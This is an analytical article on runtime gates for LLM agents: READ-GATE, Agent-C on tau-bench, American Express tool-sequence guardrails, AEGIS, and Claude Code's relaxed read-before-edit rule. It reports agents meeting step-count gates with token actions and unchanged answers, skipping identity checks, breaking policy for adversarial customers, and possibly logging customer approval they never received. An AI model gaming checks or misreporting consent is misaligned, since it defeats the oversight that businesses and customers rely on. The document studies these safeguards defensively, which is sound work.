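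Part of the failure seems to come from the agent mistaking the inserted text for a message from the user. In the roller-coaster example, the agent with the gate read a passage and correctly answered "Wicked Twister". The agent with the insertion received the same text, but it thanked the user for the additional context, asked whether to re-evaluate, and never gave an answer. On HotpotQA, the agent with the gate correctly answered 53 questions that the agent with the insertion got wrong, and 21 of those wrong answers contained similar conversational replies.

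In a follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions, Roh and Han presented the inserted text as the result of a read that the agent had not requested. This gained 5.2 points over no gate, compared with 4.4 for putting the text in a user message and 8.2 for READ-GATE. They cautiously suggest that committing to the read makes the agent use the text better. However, the 3-point difference between READ-GATE and the unrequested read is small for a sample of this size, and their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

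A simpler possible explanation is that the gate did better because it let agents choose which passage to read. The insertion always supplied the top search result, but agents that the gate had refused chose that result only half the time. Otherwise they picked a passage further down the list, presumably because its snippet looked more useful. A test that inserted the passage the agent would have chosen could distinguish between the two explanations.

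These results might seem to count against fetching data before the model starts, a common way of building business agents. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* describes how to do this in the company's language for defining agents. In its example, the script checks whether it already holds a summary of the customer's order. If not, it looks up the order by the customer's email address and stores the result. Once it has the summary, it builds a prompt that includes it and sends the prompt to the model. In a second example, if the order is at most 60 days old, the prompt offers the model an action that creates a return. Otherwise, the prompt includes an instruction to explain that the return period has expired.

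Salesforce's pattern and the insertion both supply text that the agent did not request. The insertion interrupts an agent that has already decided on an answer and gives it an unexplained passage, while Salesforce's pattern supplies the data before the model answers, in a prompt that explains what the data is and how to use it. Choosing the data is also much easier with Salesforce's pattern. A shop knows in advance that a question about an order needs that customer's order, which it can look up by email address. Nobody can know in advance which Wikipedia passage will answer a question with several parts, because the second search often depends on what the first one found.

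The poor results for insertion are therefore weak evidence against fetching first. Salesforce gives no measurements of its own, so the pattern's effect on errors is unknown. For a predictable look-up, though, it has a clear advantage over a gate, because the agent can't skip the step and loses no time to a refusal. The return example also uses the content of the evidence, since code checks the order's age before the prompt offers the action. One drawback is that the script fetches the order even for a customer who wanted something else. Another is that it fetches the order only when the stored summary is empty, so a long conversation could continue with an outdated status unless the developer adds a refresh.

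### Reasoning effort and evidence gathering

gpt-5-mini read more when it reasoned more. Raising its reasoning effort from minimal to medium cut the odds of a discipline failure by 78% and the odds of a post-gold-read failure by 49%. READ-GATE, which made the agent open a passage, cut the odds of a discipline failure by 62% but did not reduce post-gold-read failures. Among the runs where the agent read something both with and without the gate, the odds of a post-gold-read failure were the same.

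Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. Roh and Han gave it the same tools, without the gate, and compared runs with hidden reasoning switched off to runs with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens. With the budget, the share of answers given without reading rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue. Out of 1,000 questions on each dataset, the model got 44, 67 and 73 fewer right.

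One question asked for the genus of a virus, given the symptoms of the disease it causes. Without hidden reasoning, the model searched, read a passage that linked the symptoms to yellow fever and answered "Flavivirus". With the 1,024-token budget, it used every token, searched once, read nothing and restated the symptoms without naming a genus.

Skipped reading explains only part of the loss in accuracy. The model had stopped reading in about half of the 2WikiMultiHopQA answers that went from right to wrong. In most of the others it read as much as before, and some of those answers broke off mid-sentence because the reasoning had used up part of the allowed output. The evidence that the model read less is strong, but the drop in accuracy is partly due to the test's output limit.

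Newer models differ in the same way. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions about files, databases, documents and the web. Among other things, they measured how often a model answered without using any tool, which is a more serious omission than searching without reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which does no hidden reasoning by default, answered without a tool on 24% of the tasks in KramaBench, a set of questions about large collections of data files. That share fell to 8% at medium reasoning effort and 3% at high effort, and accuracy rose from 37% to about 70%. GPT-5.5 reasons by default but still answered 89% of the same tasks without a tool. High effort reduced that only to 78%, with no clear gain in accuracy.

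*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that as reasoning effort rose, agents sometimes spent a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had and more on retrieving, interpreting and verifying information, though this varied greatly from task to task. Developers therefore cannot assume that a higher setting makes an agent check its evidence or stops it from doing so. They need logs from the particular model at the particular setting to measure how often it answers without reading its sources.

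### Tests on stronger models

READ-GATE has only been tried on small or inexpensive models. The nearest test on a stronger model is also in *Same Context, Different Agents*, where Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a gate that rejected any final answer until the agent had run at least one action, such as a database query, a piece of code or a web search. Accuracy rose from 22% to 40% on KramaBench and from 8% to 22% on HybridDeepResearch, where the agent must link facts from a database and the web. It rose only from 3% to 6% on multiple-choice questions from FDABench, which also combine a database with documents and the web.

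Two of these gains are larger than any READ-GATE achieved on a full dataset, which is understandable because the model had been skipping the evidence on about nine tasks in ten. But the agent did the least the gate would accept, averaging 1.0 to 1.2 actions, and in 50–86% of runs it then gave the same answer it had given before looking. Sourati and colleagues also tried refusing the answer until the agent had made many more model calls, but the agent kept repeating its answer until it met the quota, and the results were no better.

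Any gate that only counts steps doesn't check whether the agent used the evidence it looked up. The trace shows a look-up followed by an answer either way, so a run can follow the rule even when the answer is a guess.

A more demanding arrangement worked much better for GPT-5.5. A planning agent split each question into parts, specialist agents had to return evidence for each part, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back. Accuracy reached 73% on KramaBench, 53% on HybridDeepResearch and 40% on the FDABench questions, at roughly 1.6 to 3 times the cost of the simple gate. But the arrangement lowered the average accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by 5 points. Those three already used tools in almost every run. Extra procedure also hurt gpt-5-mini at medium effort, which was already looking up evidence.

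None of these studies put a simple read gate on the three strongest models, but it would seldom block them. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, reports similar habits in other recent models. After an initial search, they spent the middle of their runs opening and reading the sources they had found. Claude Fable 5 called the page-reading tool more often than any other. READ-GATE is most useful for cheap models on low settings and for the occasional stronger model with GPT-5.5's habit.

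Agents that do read must also judge when they have read enough, which is harder. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, gave gpt-4o-mini a checklist of the sub-questions in each question and let it answer only once no item was open or its search budget had run out. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, wrong answers with a necessary passage missing fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. The model decided when an item was settled, and it often did so too early. It also gave up more often. Some of the drop in missing-passage errors comes from labelling, because the checklist exposes premature decisions that would otherwise count as missing evidence.

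*AgenticRAGTracer*, another test of multi-step search, traces most failures to chains that end too soon or go on too long. GPT-5 answered only 22.6% of the test's hardest questions correctly. READ-GATE addresses only the chains that end before the first read, and the results at medium effort suggest that it can make overlong chains worse.

### From answers to external actions

All of READ-GATE's results concern questions about Wikipedia, which a model may be able to answer from memory. Roh and Han examined 282 correct answers that the agent gave without reading. In 34 of them, nothing it had retrieved was connected to the right evidence, so it had probably remembered the answer. Memory is much less help with a company's own records, since the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Answering without reading should cause more errors there, and a gate may help more.

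The scoring would also have to change for actions such as refunds. In these experiments, a correct answer counts as a success even if the agent gave it without reading the evidence, and a gate that interrupts such an answer gets no credit. But a business may want to stop a refund that an agent pays without looking at the order, even if the customer turns out to deserve it. The experiments also score an agent that runs out of steps and gives no answer the same as one that answers wrongly. With a refund, running out of steps would delay the payment, while a wrong decision could lose money. The eight failures on 2WikiMultiHopQA at medium effort would be less worrying if the agent had been handling payments, because none of them involved a complete but wrong answer.

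Agents may also check more carefully when the stakes are high, which would make a gate less necessary. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked models to make deployment decisions and let them inspect safety evidence first, at a cost. They inspected much more often when the possible harm was severe, and less often when the evidence was expensive. The likelihood of a problem mattered much less, and raising it from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. An agent with these habits would probably check before a deletion it recognised as dangerous, but it could skip the check before a routine action that often goes wrong.

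## Enforcing the order of steps in customer service

READ-GATE lets an agent answer after reading any passage. A rule that loose would be dangerous in customer service, where looking up one customer does not justify opening another customer's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that can detect this mismatch by checking each proposed tool call against the trace and the current contents of the company's database.

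They tested it on τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a set of simulated customer-service conversations. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script for each task. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. The retail part has 115 tasks, such as returning a camera, and the airline part has 50, such as booking or changing a flight.

### One rule in full

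The retail policy tells the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. In one task, a customer called Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a digital camera. The agent has a tool that opens orders by number, so it can easily skip the identity check. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, an earlier safeguard, skipped the check and disclosed details of the order.

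Agent-C's rule covers every step $t$ at which the agent proposes to open an order $o$. For a look-up by email, it requires

$$\text{open}(o)\text{ at } t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s<t:\ \text{look-up at } s,\quad r_s \neq \text{not found},\quad r_s = \text{owner}(o)$$

Here $r_s$ is the customer ID that the look-up at step $s$ returned, and $\text{owner}(o)$ is the customer ID that the database holds for the order. The agent must already have completed a successful customer look-up that returned the owner of this order. The full rule also requires the order to exist. An equivalent rule covers look-ups by name and zip code, and the agent needs to satisfy only one of the two rules.

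These conditions match the first three of the five requirements listed earlier: the step took place, it succeeded, and it concerned the same object. Another task shows why the third matters. A customer, Sophia Hernandez, identifies herself correctly and then asks to return a laptop from an order that belongs to Ethan Thomas. AgentSpec, a rule-based safeguard, let the agent try to open the order because she had passed the identity check. Agent-C compared her ID with the order owner's and did not allow it, and the agent eventually transferred the case to a human.

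The rule is only as reliable as the shop's method of identifying customers. The look-up tool finds the account for an email address but doesn't check that the customer controls that address, so an impostor who knows the address would pass. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent got the address from the customer, a problem covered in a later section.

### From a proposed call to a decision

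Agent-C handles each step of a conversation as follows.

1. It parses the model's output into a tool name and arguments, and checks that the arguments are complete and of the right type.
2. It queries the database through small read-only functions that the tools' developers supply, such as one that returns the owner of an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the extended trace, with the rules, to a logic solver. This is a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true at once.
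4. If the solver finds that they can, the tool runs and Agent-C records the result. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C stops trying and adds an error message to the conversation with the possible reasons. The agent can respond to the message on its next turn.

The solver does not require the rules to be fully satisfied already. It tests whether the agent could still satisfy them by continuing in some way:

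$$\text{trace} \wedge \text{proposed call} \wedge \text{rules} \quad\text{has a solution}$$

If the agent opens an order without a prior look-up, no later step can correct this, because the look-up must come before the opening. The statements then contradict each other, so Agent-C blocks the call. *Sapien* (2026), a later policy engine, applies essentially the same test. It permits a call only if the resulting sequence of calls is the beginning of one that the policy allows.

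In one retail task, the customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The small model Qwen3-8B first proposed opening the order, and Agent-C refused. The model then looked up the customer by name and zip code and completed the exchange without breaking a rule. With DynaGuard, the same model opened the order without identifying the customer, was later refused many times, and failed the task.

### Open-weight and closed models

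How Agent-C replaces a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C can control the text as the model generates it. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C deletes the call but keeps the model's processing of the conversation before it. It also penalises the rejected text so that the model is less likely to repeat it.

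This method needs the probability of every possible next token, which companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal. For these models, Agent-C waits for a complete call and, if the solver rejects it, sends the whole conversation again. Both versions give the same protection, because no tool runs until the solver has accepted the call.

The second method uses more tokens. Kamath and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-8B, which allows both. Sending the conversation again raised the input per model call from 4,156 to 5,437 tokens on retail tasks and from 3,885 to 6,522 on airline tasks. The output rose from 359 to 600 tokens on retail tasks and from 415 to 899 on airline tasks. The agent's success rate also fell, from 42.1% to 36.5% on retail tasks and from 39.3% to 36.7% on airline tasks.

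### Which rules blocking can enforce

A gate can enforce "A before B" by checking the trace when the agent proposes B and refusing B if A hasn't happened. The rule holds even if the agent never does A, because then it never does B either.

A rule that B must eventually follow A is different, because the gate can't enforce it by refusing a call. For example, a shop may require a confirmation email after every refund. When the agent proposes the refund, the gate should allow it, because the email can still follow. The same is true at every later step. If the agent ends the conversation without sending the email, it has broken the rule without making any call that the gate should have refused.

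Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved this limit for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every violation happens at a definite step and can't be repaired afterward. Warning the program instead of stopping it, as Agent-C does, doesn't make any more rules enforceable. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but it can't make the seller act.

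Agent-C's language includes "after" rules, and the same limit applies to them. When the model ends a conversation, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver once more. If a required step is missing, the run ends with an error status. This check detects the missing email but does not send it. The proof that Agent-C's runs comply with the rules covers only runs that end normally.

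One way around the limit is to set a deadline that counts steps. If the agent must send the email within its next three tool calls, a gate can refuse any call except the email once the deadline is near. Schneider points out that a deadline in seconds is harder to enforce, because time keeps passing even after a monitor stops the program.

The gate can also perform missing steps as well as block actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor can enforce some rules beyond safety properties if it can insert actions and hold back the program's. The shop's software could send the confirmation email itself after each refund, which is probably the best solution here because the email's contents are predictable. This would be less suitable if the missing step required a choice, such as which replacement product to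 offer.

### Results on τ-bench

Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A correct refund does not count toward utility if the agent opened the order too early.

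The conformance averages combine the existing tasks with 34 adversarial tasks that Kamath and colleagues added, 17 retail and 17 airline, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling someone else's order. The table reports the two groups separately. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent broke the rules and did what the customer wanted.

| Without → with Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
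|---|---|---|
| Conformance, ordinary retail | 93.0% → 100% | 91.9% → 100% |
| Conformance, ordinary airline | 70.0% → 100% | 71.3% → 100% |
| Conformance, adversarial retail | 23.5% → 100% | 70.6% → 100% |
| Conformance, adversarial airline | 47.1% → 100% | 78.4% → 100% |
| Harm, adversarial retail | 29.4% → 0% | 3.9% → 0% |
| Harm, adversarial airline | 11.8% → 0% | 2.0% → 0% |
| Utility, ordinary retail | 76.5% → 80.5% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
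| Utility, ordinary airline | 42.0% → 43.5% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

Without the gate, both models conformed about 86% of the time on ordinary tasks, so the gate improved conformance on those tasks by about 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall figure is lower because of the adversarial tasks. It broke a rule in 13 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks and did what the customer wanted in 5.

The utility figures in the summary don't follow from the detailed results. When the retail and airline results are weighted by number of tasks, utility rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.2 points) and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5 (3.3 points). The summary gives gains of 3.4 and 4.5 points. Both sets of figures show a small improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain on airline tasks is less than one task out of 50.

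### Comparison with AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two earlier safeguards, using only Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each proposed call. AgentSpec is a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In these tests, both safeguards rejected any call they found to break the policy, and the agent received an error message. The table gives the results on ordinary tasks for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three models tested.

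| Qwen3-32B | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard made the agent much less useful on retail tasks than it was with no safeguard. In the tea-kettle task, the judge let the first forbidden call through and then blocked many later ones, which may explain why. DynaGuard also did not make the agent reliably safer. On the adversarial retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, the harm rate was 19.6% with DynaGuard and 13.7% with no safeguard, a difference of only one task in 17.

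AgentSpec did better, and with Qwen3-32B it beat Agent-C on airline utility by about 3 points. Its main disadvantage, according to Kamath and colleagues, is that its rules cannot refer to the database's contents, so it could require an identity check but could not check that the customer owned the order. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because Agent-C's developers also wrote the AgentSpec rules. Somebody who knew AgentSpec better might have written stronger ones, but Agent-C would still have the advantage of reading the database.

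### Why a gate can raise utility

An agent scores higher on utility with a gate partly because utility is defined to exclude tasks completed while breaking a rule. Suppose an agent opens an order, then identifies the customer, and then makes the right exchange. Without a gate, this counts as a failure because the first two steps are in the wrong order. With a gate, Agent-C refuses the first call, the agent identifies the customer, and the same exchange counts as a success. The customer gets the same service in both cases. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many tasks the unguarded agents completed while breaking a rule, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from this difference in counting.

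The gate can also improve the final result by blocking changes that would spoil it, as in the airline tests of Reddy and colleagues. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the newer version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, consists of tasks where the agent must refuse and tasks where it must make the correct change. Blocking forbidden changes helps with the refusal tasks. The gate may also help the agent make the correct change, because the error message it returns for a premature call may lead the agent to a step it had forgotten.

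These effects were largest for weak models. Agent-C raised utility on retail tasks from 17.5% to 52.8% for Qwen3-14B and from 11.3% to 42.1% for Qwen3-8B. Stronger models commit fewer violations, and preventing one does not guarantee that the task succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 15 of the 50 airline tasks. The gate prevented all of these violations but raised the number of successful tasks by less than one, so most of those 15 tasks must have failed for other reasons or stalled after the refusal.

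Not every gate helps. READ-GATE lowered accuracy on some questions when gpt-5-mini reasoned for longer, and Reddy and colleagues saw no benefit from their gates on retail tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect. A small rise in utility for a frontier model is therefore weak evidence that gates make agents more capable. The stronger argument for Agent-C is that it eliminated the violations without reducing utility.

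### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C's perfect score follows from its design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. A lower score would have pointed to a bug in the software or a mismatch between the rules and the scoring. The proof does not show that the rules express what the company meant, and it assumes that no other process changes the database while Agent-C is checking it.

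Agent-C's refund rule is looser than the policy it translates. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, while the rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it drops the requirement that the gift card already exist, so the rule alone would accept an invented one. In practice the refund tool may reject an unknown card, and some adversarial tasks in which customers tried to switch an order to a gift card they didn't have caused no harm. But the company would still be relying on something other than the rule to block such refunds.

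Another check, "items_exchangeable", passes if the number of different items the customer returns equals the number of different new items. By itself, it would allow a customer to exchange a kettle for a lamp.

Customer confirmation is the most serious case. The τ-bench policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit approval before it changes anything, but the benchmark has no tool that records approval. Kamath and colleagues added one, called "action_confirmed", which the agent is supposed to call once the customer has agreed. The gate then checks that the recorded confirmation names the same action and order as the attempted change, but it does not check that the customer said yes. An agent that called the tool without asking would pass, and the trace would contain a fabricated record of the customer's approval.

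*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, of which 88.7% included a change to the database. A search found explicit words of permission from the customer before the change in only 52.5% of all runs, or about 59% of those with a change. The search may have missed some approvals that were worded differently, but such wording is a poor basis for an automatic check. Having the software record the customer's click on an approval button would be far more reliable than the agent's report.

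### Translating a policy into rules

Kamath and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the rules. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the list of tools, a worked example with an explanation, and a list of 11 database checks that people had already programmed. With Claude's rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

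The two sets of rules scored equally but differ in how they protect customers' personal details. In the appendix, the handwritten rule for opening those details requires an earlier look-up that returned the same customer ID. Claude's version, as printed, requires a successful look-up by email but accepts any customer ID in the request that follows. An agent could therefore identify one customer and open another's details. The test was unlikely to reveal this because customers in ordinary tasks normally ask about their own accounts. The adversarial tasks would have been a better test, but Kamath and colleagues do not report results for them with Claude's rules.

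Claude's version also lists six actions that change an order and states for each that the agent must first have read the customer's details. Claude joined the six statements with "or", so a run has to satisfy only one of them, and a run that never cancels an order satisfies the statement about cancelling automatically. The list would reject only a run that broke all six. Kamath and colleagues regard the statements as harmless extra checks, but a person reading the rule quickly could believe that it protects all six actions.

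*Soteria* (2026), which describes a later system for verifying agents' plans and enforcing rules as they run, reports similar errors. Formalising the policies took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated rules. When the researchers audited their results, they still found rules that they had encoded wrongly and others that were missing. A few hours is little work for a company, but the researchers made their corrections by examining test results. A company that deploys a new gate has no such results until it runs its own realistic tests, which should include customers who try to cheat.

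Schneider described a related problem long before language models. A rule against sending messages works only if "send" covers every way the program can send one, including obscure ways. The PocketOS deletion, sent from a shell, is an example of this problem. In a shop, a rule about opening orders has to cover every tool that reveals what a customer bought.

Better programming would not be enough to enforce some policies. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a company. Two of the agent's requirements are easy to enforce before it acts, because the software has the relevant facts in advance and can apply a definite rule to them. Purchase orders may go only to approved vendors, and purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval.

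A third requirement is that the agent's ranking of suppliers remain "fair, explainable, and contestable". Koch rates this as a poor candidate for a gate because "fair and contestable" is too open-ended to encode safely. Reasonable people disagree about whether a ranking should favour price, reliability or small local firms, and code cannot settle the disagreement. A supplier's ability to contest the ranking also depends largely on what the company does after the decision, which no earlier check can guarantee. Koch recommends handling the requirement through the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions. Koch supports this proposal with reasoning rather than experiments, but it fits Schneider's result well.

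A developer could substitute a measurable rule, such as requiring the agent to obtain three quotes before ranking suppliers. The gate can count quotes, and the rule might help. But the agent could still favour a supplier for a bad reason, and the company might then treat a passed check as proof of fairness. *Sapien* instead lets a policy include conditions in ordinary language, which a language model evaluates. That model can make mistakes, as with DynaGuard, so this approach is better suited to flagging doubtful rankings for a person to review than to approving them.

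### American Express's tool sequence guardrails

Companies have started to describe similar designs. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (30 July 2026) introduces "tool sequence guardrails". Its example is a money transfer with four steps: verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and execute the transfer. If the agent requests the transfer before approval, the guardrail rejects the request and returns a message identifying the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or escalate the case.

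The design has three checks. The first confirms that the required steps are complete, and the second confirms that the action comes at the right point in the workflow. The third limits how often an action can run, which stops an agent from retrying endlessly or repeating a step that should happen only once. Blocking can enforce all three. According to the article, teams in many implementations define the rules in a configuration file. This is simpler than Agent-C's logical formulas and easier for non-programmers to review.

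The simplicity may weaken the safeguard. The article describes checks on which steps the agent has completed, but not on whether those steps concerned the same account or amount as the action that follows. If an implementation tracked only the names of the steps, an approval for a €50 transfer could allow a €5,000 transfer. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by binding each confirmation to one action and its details.

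American Express presents the guardrails as a design pattern. It gives no figures for errors prevented, tasks completed or time added, and does not say whether its own systems use them. The article is little more than evidence that a large financial company takes the problem seriously.

### The time that checks take

Agent-C increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. The slowdown from Agent-C was proportionally greater for smaller models. On retail tasks, the average rose from 130 to 272 seconds for Qwen3-14B and from 149 to 331 seconds for Qwen3-8B. Some of the extra time was worthwhile, because the agents completed many more tasks. Kamath and colleagues do not report times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, which need the more expensive method of resending the conversation.

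Token use per model call changed much less. For Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, input rose 5%, from 3,738 to 3,918 tokens, and output fell 7%, from 389 to 362. These figures don't include the effect of making more calls. The delay probably comes from the extra calls and the checking itself, but the published times don't separate the two.

A simple check, like the one in Fatmi's authorisation layer, takes only milliseconds. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured a gate that searches a call's arguments for 22 dangerous patterns, such as signs of an attack on a database. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes at least a second to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis does not check the order of steps, but searching a short trace for an earlier look-up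 should take about as long if the gate already holds the trace in memory. When a call needs a person's approval, Aegis suspends the agent and waits up to five minutes for a decision.

False alarms are a bigger concern than the milliseconds. Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. An agent makes several calls per task, so the share of tasks affected is higher. With ten calls per task and independent errors, it would be

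$$1-(1-0.012)^{10} \approx 11\%$$

In all six errors, however, the gate blocked a legitimate database query because its "or" condition resembled one of the attack patterns. The gate would wrongly block an agent that writes many such queries far more than 11% of the time, but it might never wrongly block one that only calls a fixed refund tool.

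## The read-before-edit rule in Claude Code

Claude Code has a built-in gate that is stricter than READ-GATE in one respect, because it requires the agent to have read the same file it wants to change. Anthropic loosened the rule in July 2026, mainly for its newer models, so this case also shows what a developer gives up by dropping a prerequisite.

### Three checks on an edit

The agent changes part of a file with the Edit tool by quoting the passage to replace and supplying the new text. Anthropic's reference page for Claude Code's tools lists three checks that an edit must pass.

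1. The agent has read the file in the current conversation. If the file is too long and the Read tool returns only the first page, with a notice that the view is partial, the read does not count.
2. The quoted passage appears in the file exactly as the agent wrote it. One wrong space is enough to fail.
3. The passage appears only once. If it appears more often, the agent can quote more of the surrounding text to single out one place, or choose an option that replaces every occurrence.

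Suppose two functions in a file both contain the line `retries = 3`, and the agent tries to change it in one of them by quoting only that line. The edit fails because the quoted text matches two places in the file. The agent then quotes the line together with the name of the function above it, and the edit succeeds.

A separate tool, Write, creates a file or replaces an existing one completely. It requires a read only if the file already exists.

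According to an outside analysis of Claude Code by Southbridge Research, before making a change the Edit tool checked first whether the agent had read the file, then whether the file had changed since, and only then whether it contained the quoted passage. The tool therefore refused to edit a file the agent had not read, even if the agent had quoted the passage exactly.

### Files that change after the agent reads them

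An agent often shares its files with a person, a formatting program or another agent. If the agent reads a file at 10:00 and a developer fixes a bug in it at 10:02, the agent's copy is out of date. Replacing the whole file at 10:05 using that copy erases the developer's fix without an error message. The Edit tool is less dangerous because it changes only the quoted passage, but the agent may still have planned its change around code that is no longer there.

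Claude Code used to prevent this by refusing any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent's last read. The agent had to read the new version first, which gave it a chance to notice what had changed.

This protection added many tool calls in projects where a formatter tidies the file after every edit. Suppose the agent makes ten edits to one file. If it re-reads the file before each edit, it needs 20 tool calls. If it re-reads only after a refusal, it needs 29, because each of the last nine edits takes a failed attempt, a read and a second attempt. Without the rule, it would need 11 calls, one read and ten edits, as long as the formatter did not change the quoted passages. The refusals in this example prevent no harm, since the formatter changes only the layout.

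### The relaxation of July 2026

Anthropic changed the rule in version 2.1.208 of Claude Code. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.208 Major Updates*, gives the release date as 13 July 2026, and Anthropic's changelog dates it one day later. If $F_t$ is the content of the file at time $t$, and $n$ is the number of times the quoted passage appears in it, the old rule was roughly

$$\text{allow at } t \iff \exists\, s<t:\ \text{read at } s,\quad F_s = F_t,\quad n(\text{passage}, F_t) = 1$$

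For newer models, the rule is now roughly

$$\text{allow at } t \iff n(\text{passage}, F_t) = 1$$

Both formulas leave out the replace-all option and the agent's own changes to the file. The new rule also has two conditions. The Read tool must be available, and Claude Code must be able to read the file without asking the user for permission. The second condition probably exists because an agent could otherwise find out whether a private file contains a certain line by trying to replace that line.

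The table shows how Claude Code treats four kinds of change, assuming that the agent has permission to read the file.

| Proposed change | Before the relaxation, all models | Now, Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older | Now, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to an unread file, passage matches once | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Edit to a file that changed after the read, passage matches once | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
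| Edit whose quoted passage is no longer in the file | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Replacement of a whole existing file, unread | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |

Anthropic has said little about its reasons. Ishikawa's list of changes describes the second row as a fix for a bug that made edits fail on changed files "even when the target text matched uniquely". This fits the formatter example but does not explain why an agent should be able to edit a file it has never opened. *Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's summary of that week's releases, does not mention the change to editing.

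The documentation also doesn't explain why the strict rule still applies to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models. It does say that Claude Code no longer gives newer models its task-list tools by default, because these models keep track of their work without a written list and the tools take up space in the conversation. Anthropic may have reasoned similarly about reading, since the rule does little for an agent that already reliably reads files before editing them.

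The behaviour in the last row of the table changed a month later. In its notes for 10–14 August, Anthropic (2026) announced that newer models could replace an existing file without reading it first, "matching the Edit tool's rules". Consistency with the Edit tool is a weak reason for this change. In the documentation, Anthropic justifies looser rules for editing changed files by saying that "matching against the file's current content keeps this safe", but the Write tool has no quoted passage to match. A newer model can therefore replace a file when the call contains no evidence that it has seen the contents it is deleting.

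Any model that has seen only a truncated view of a file must still read the whole file before replacing it. A newer model may therefore replace a file it has never opened, but not one of which it has read only the first page. Presumably Anthropic worries that a model could mistake the first page for the whole file and write back a version without the rest.

### What an exact match can and cannot replace

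Reading a file before editing it used to ensure that the passage existed, that it was current, and that the agent had had a chance to see the surrounding code. Exact matching ensures the first two. It confirms that the passage is current more reliably than a read does, because it checks the file at the time of the edit, whereas a read may be an hour old.

It does not provide the third. Suppose a user asks for a timeout of 60 seconds. The agent has seen the line `timeout = 30` in an error message, so it replaces the line with `timeout = 60` without opening the file. The edit succeeds because the line appears only once. But the value is in minutes, according to a comment just above the line, so the timeout is now an hour. If the agent had read the file, it would probably have noticed the comment.

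The agent can match a passage it hasn't seen. Many lines of code are so common that a model can guess them, and a correct guess passes if the line occurs only once in the file. Longer passages are harder to guess, so matching ten lines is much better evidence that the agent has seen the code than matching one.

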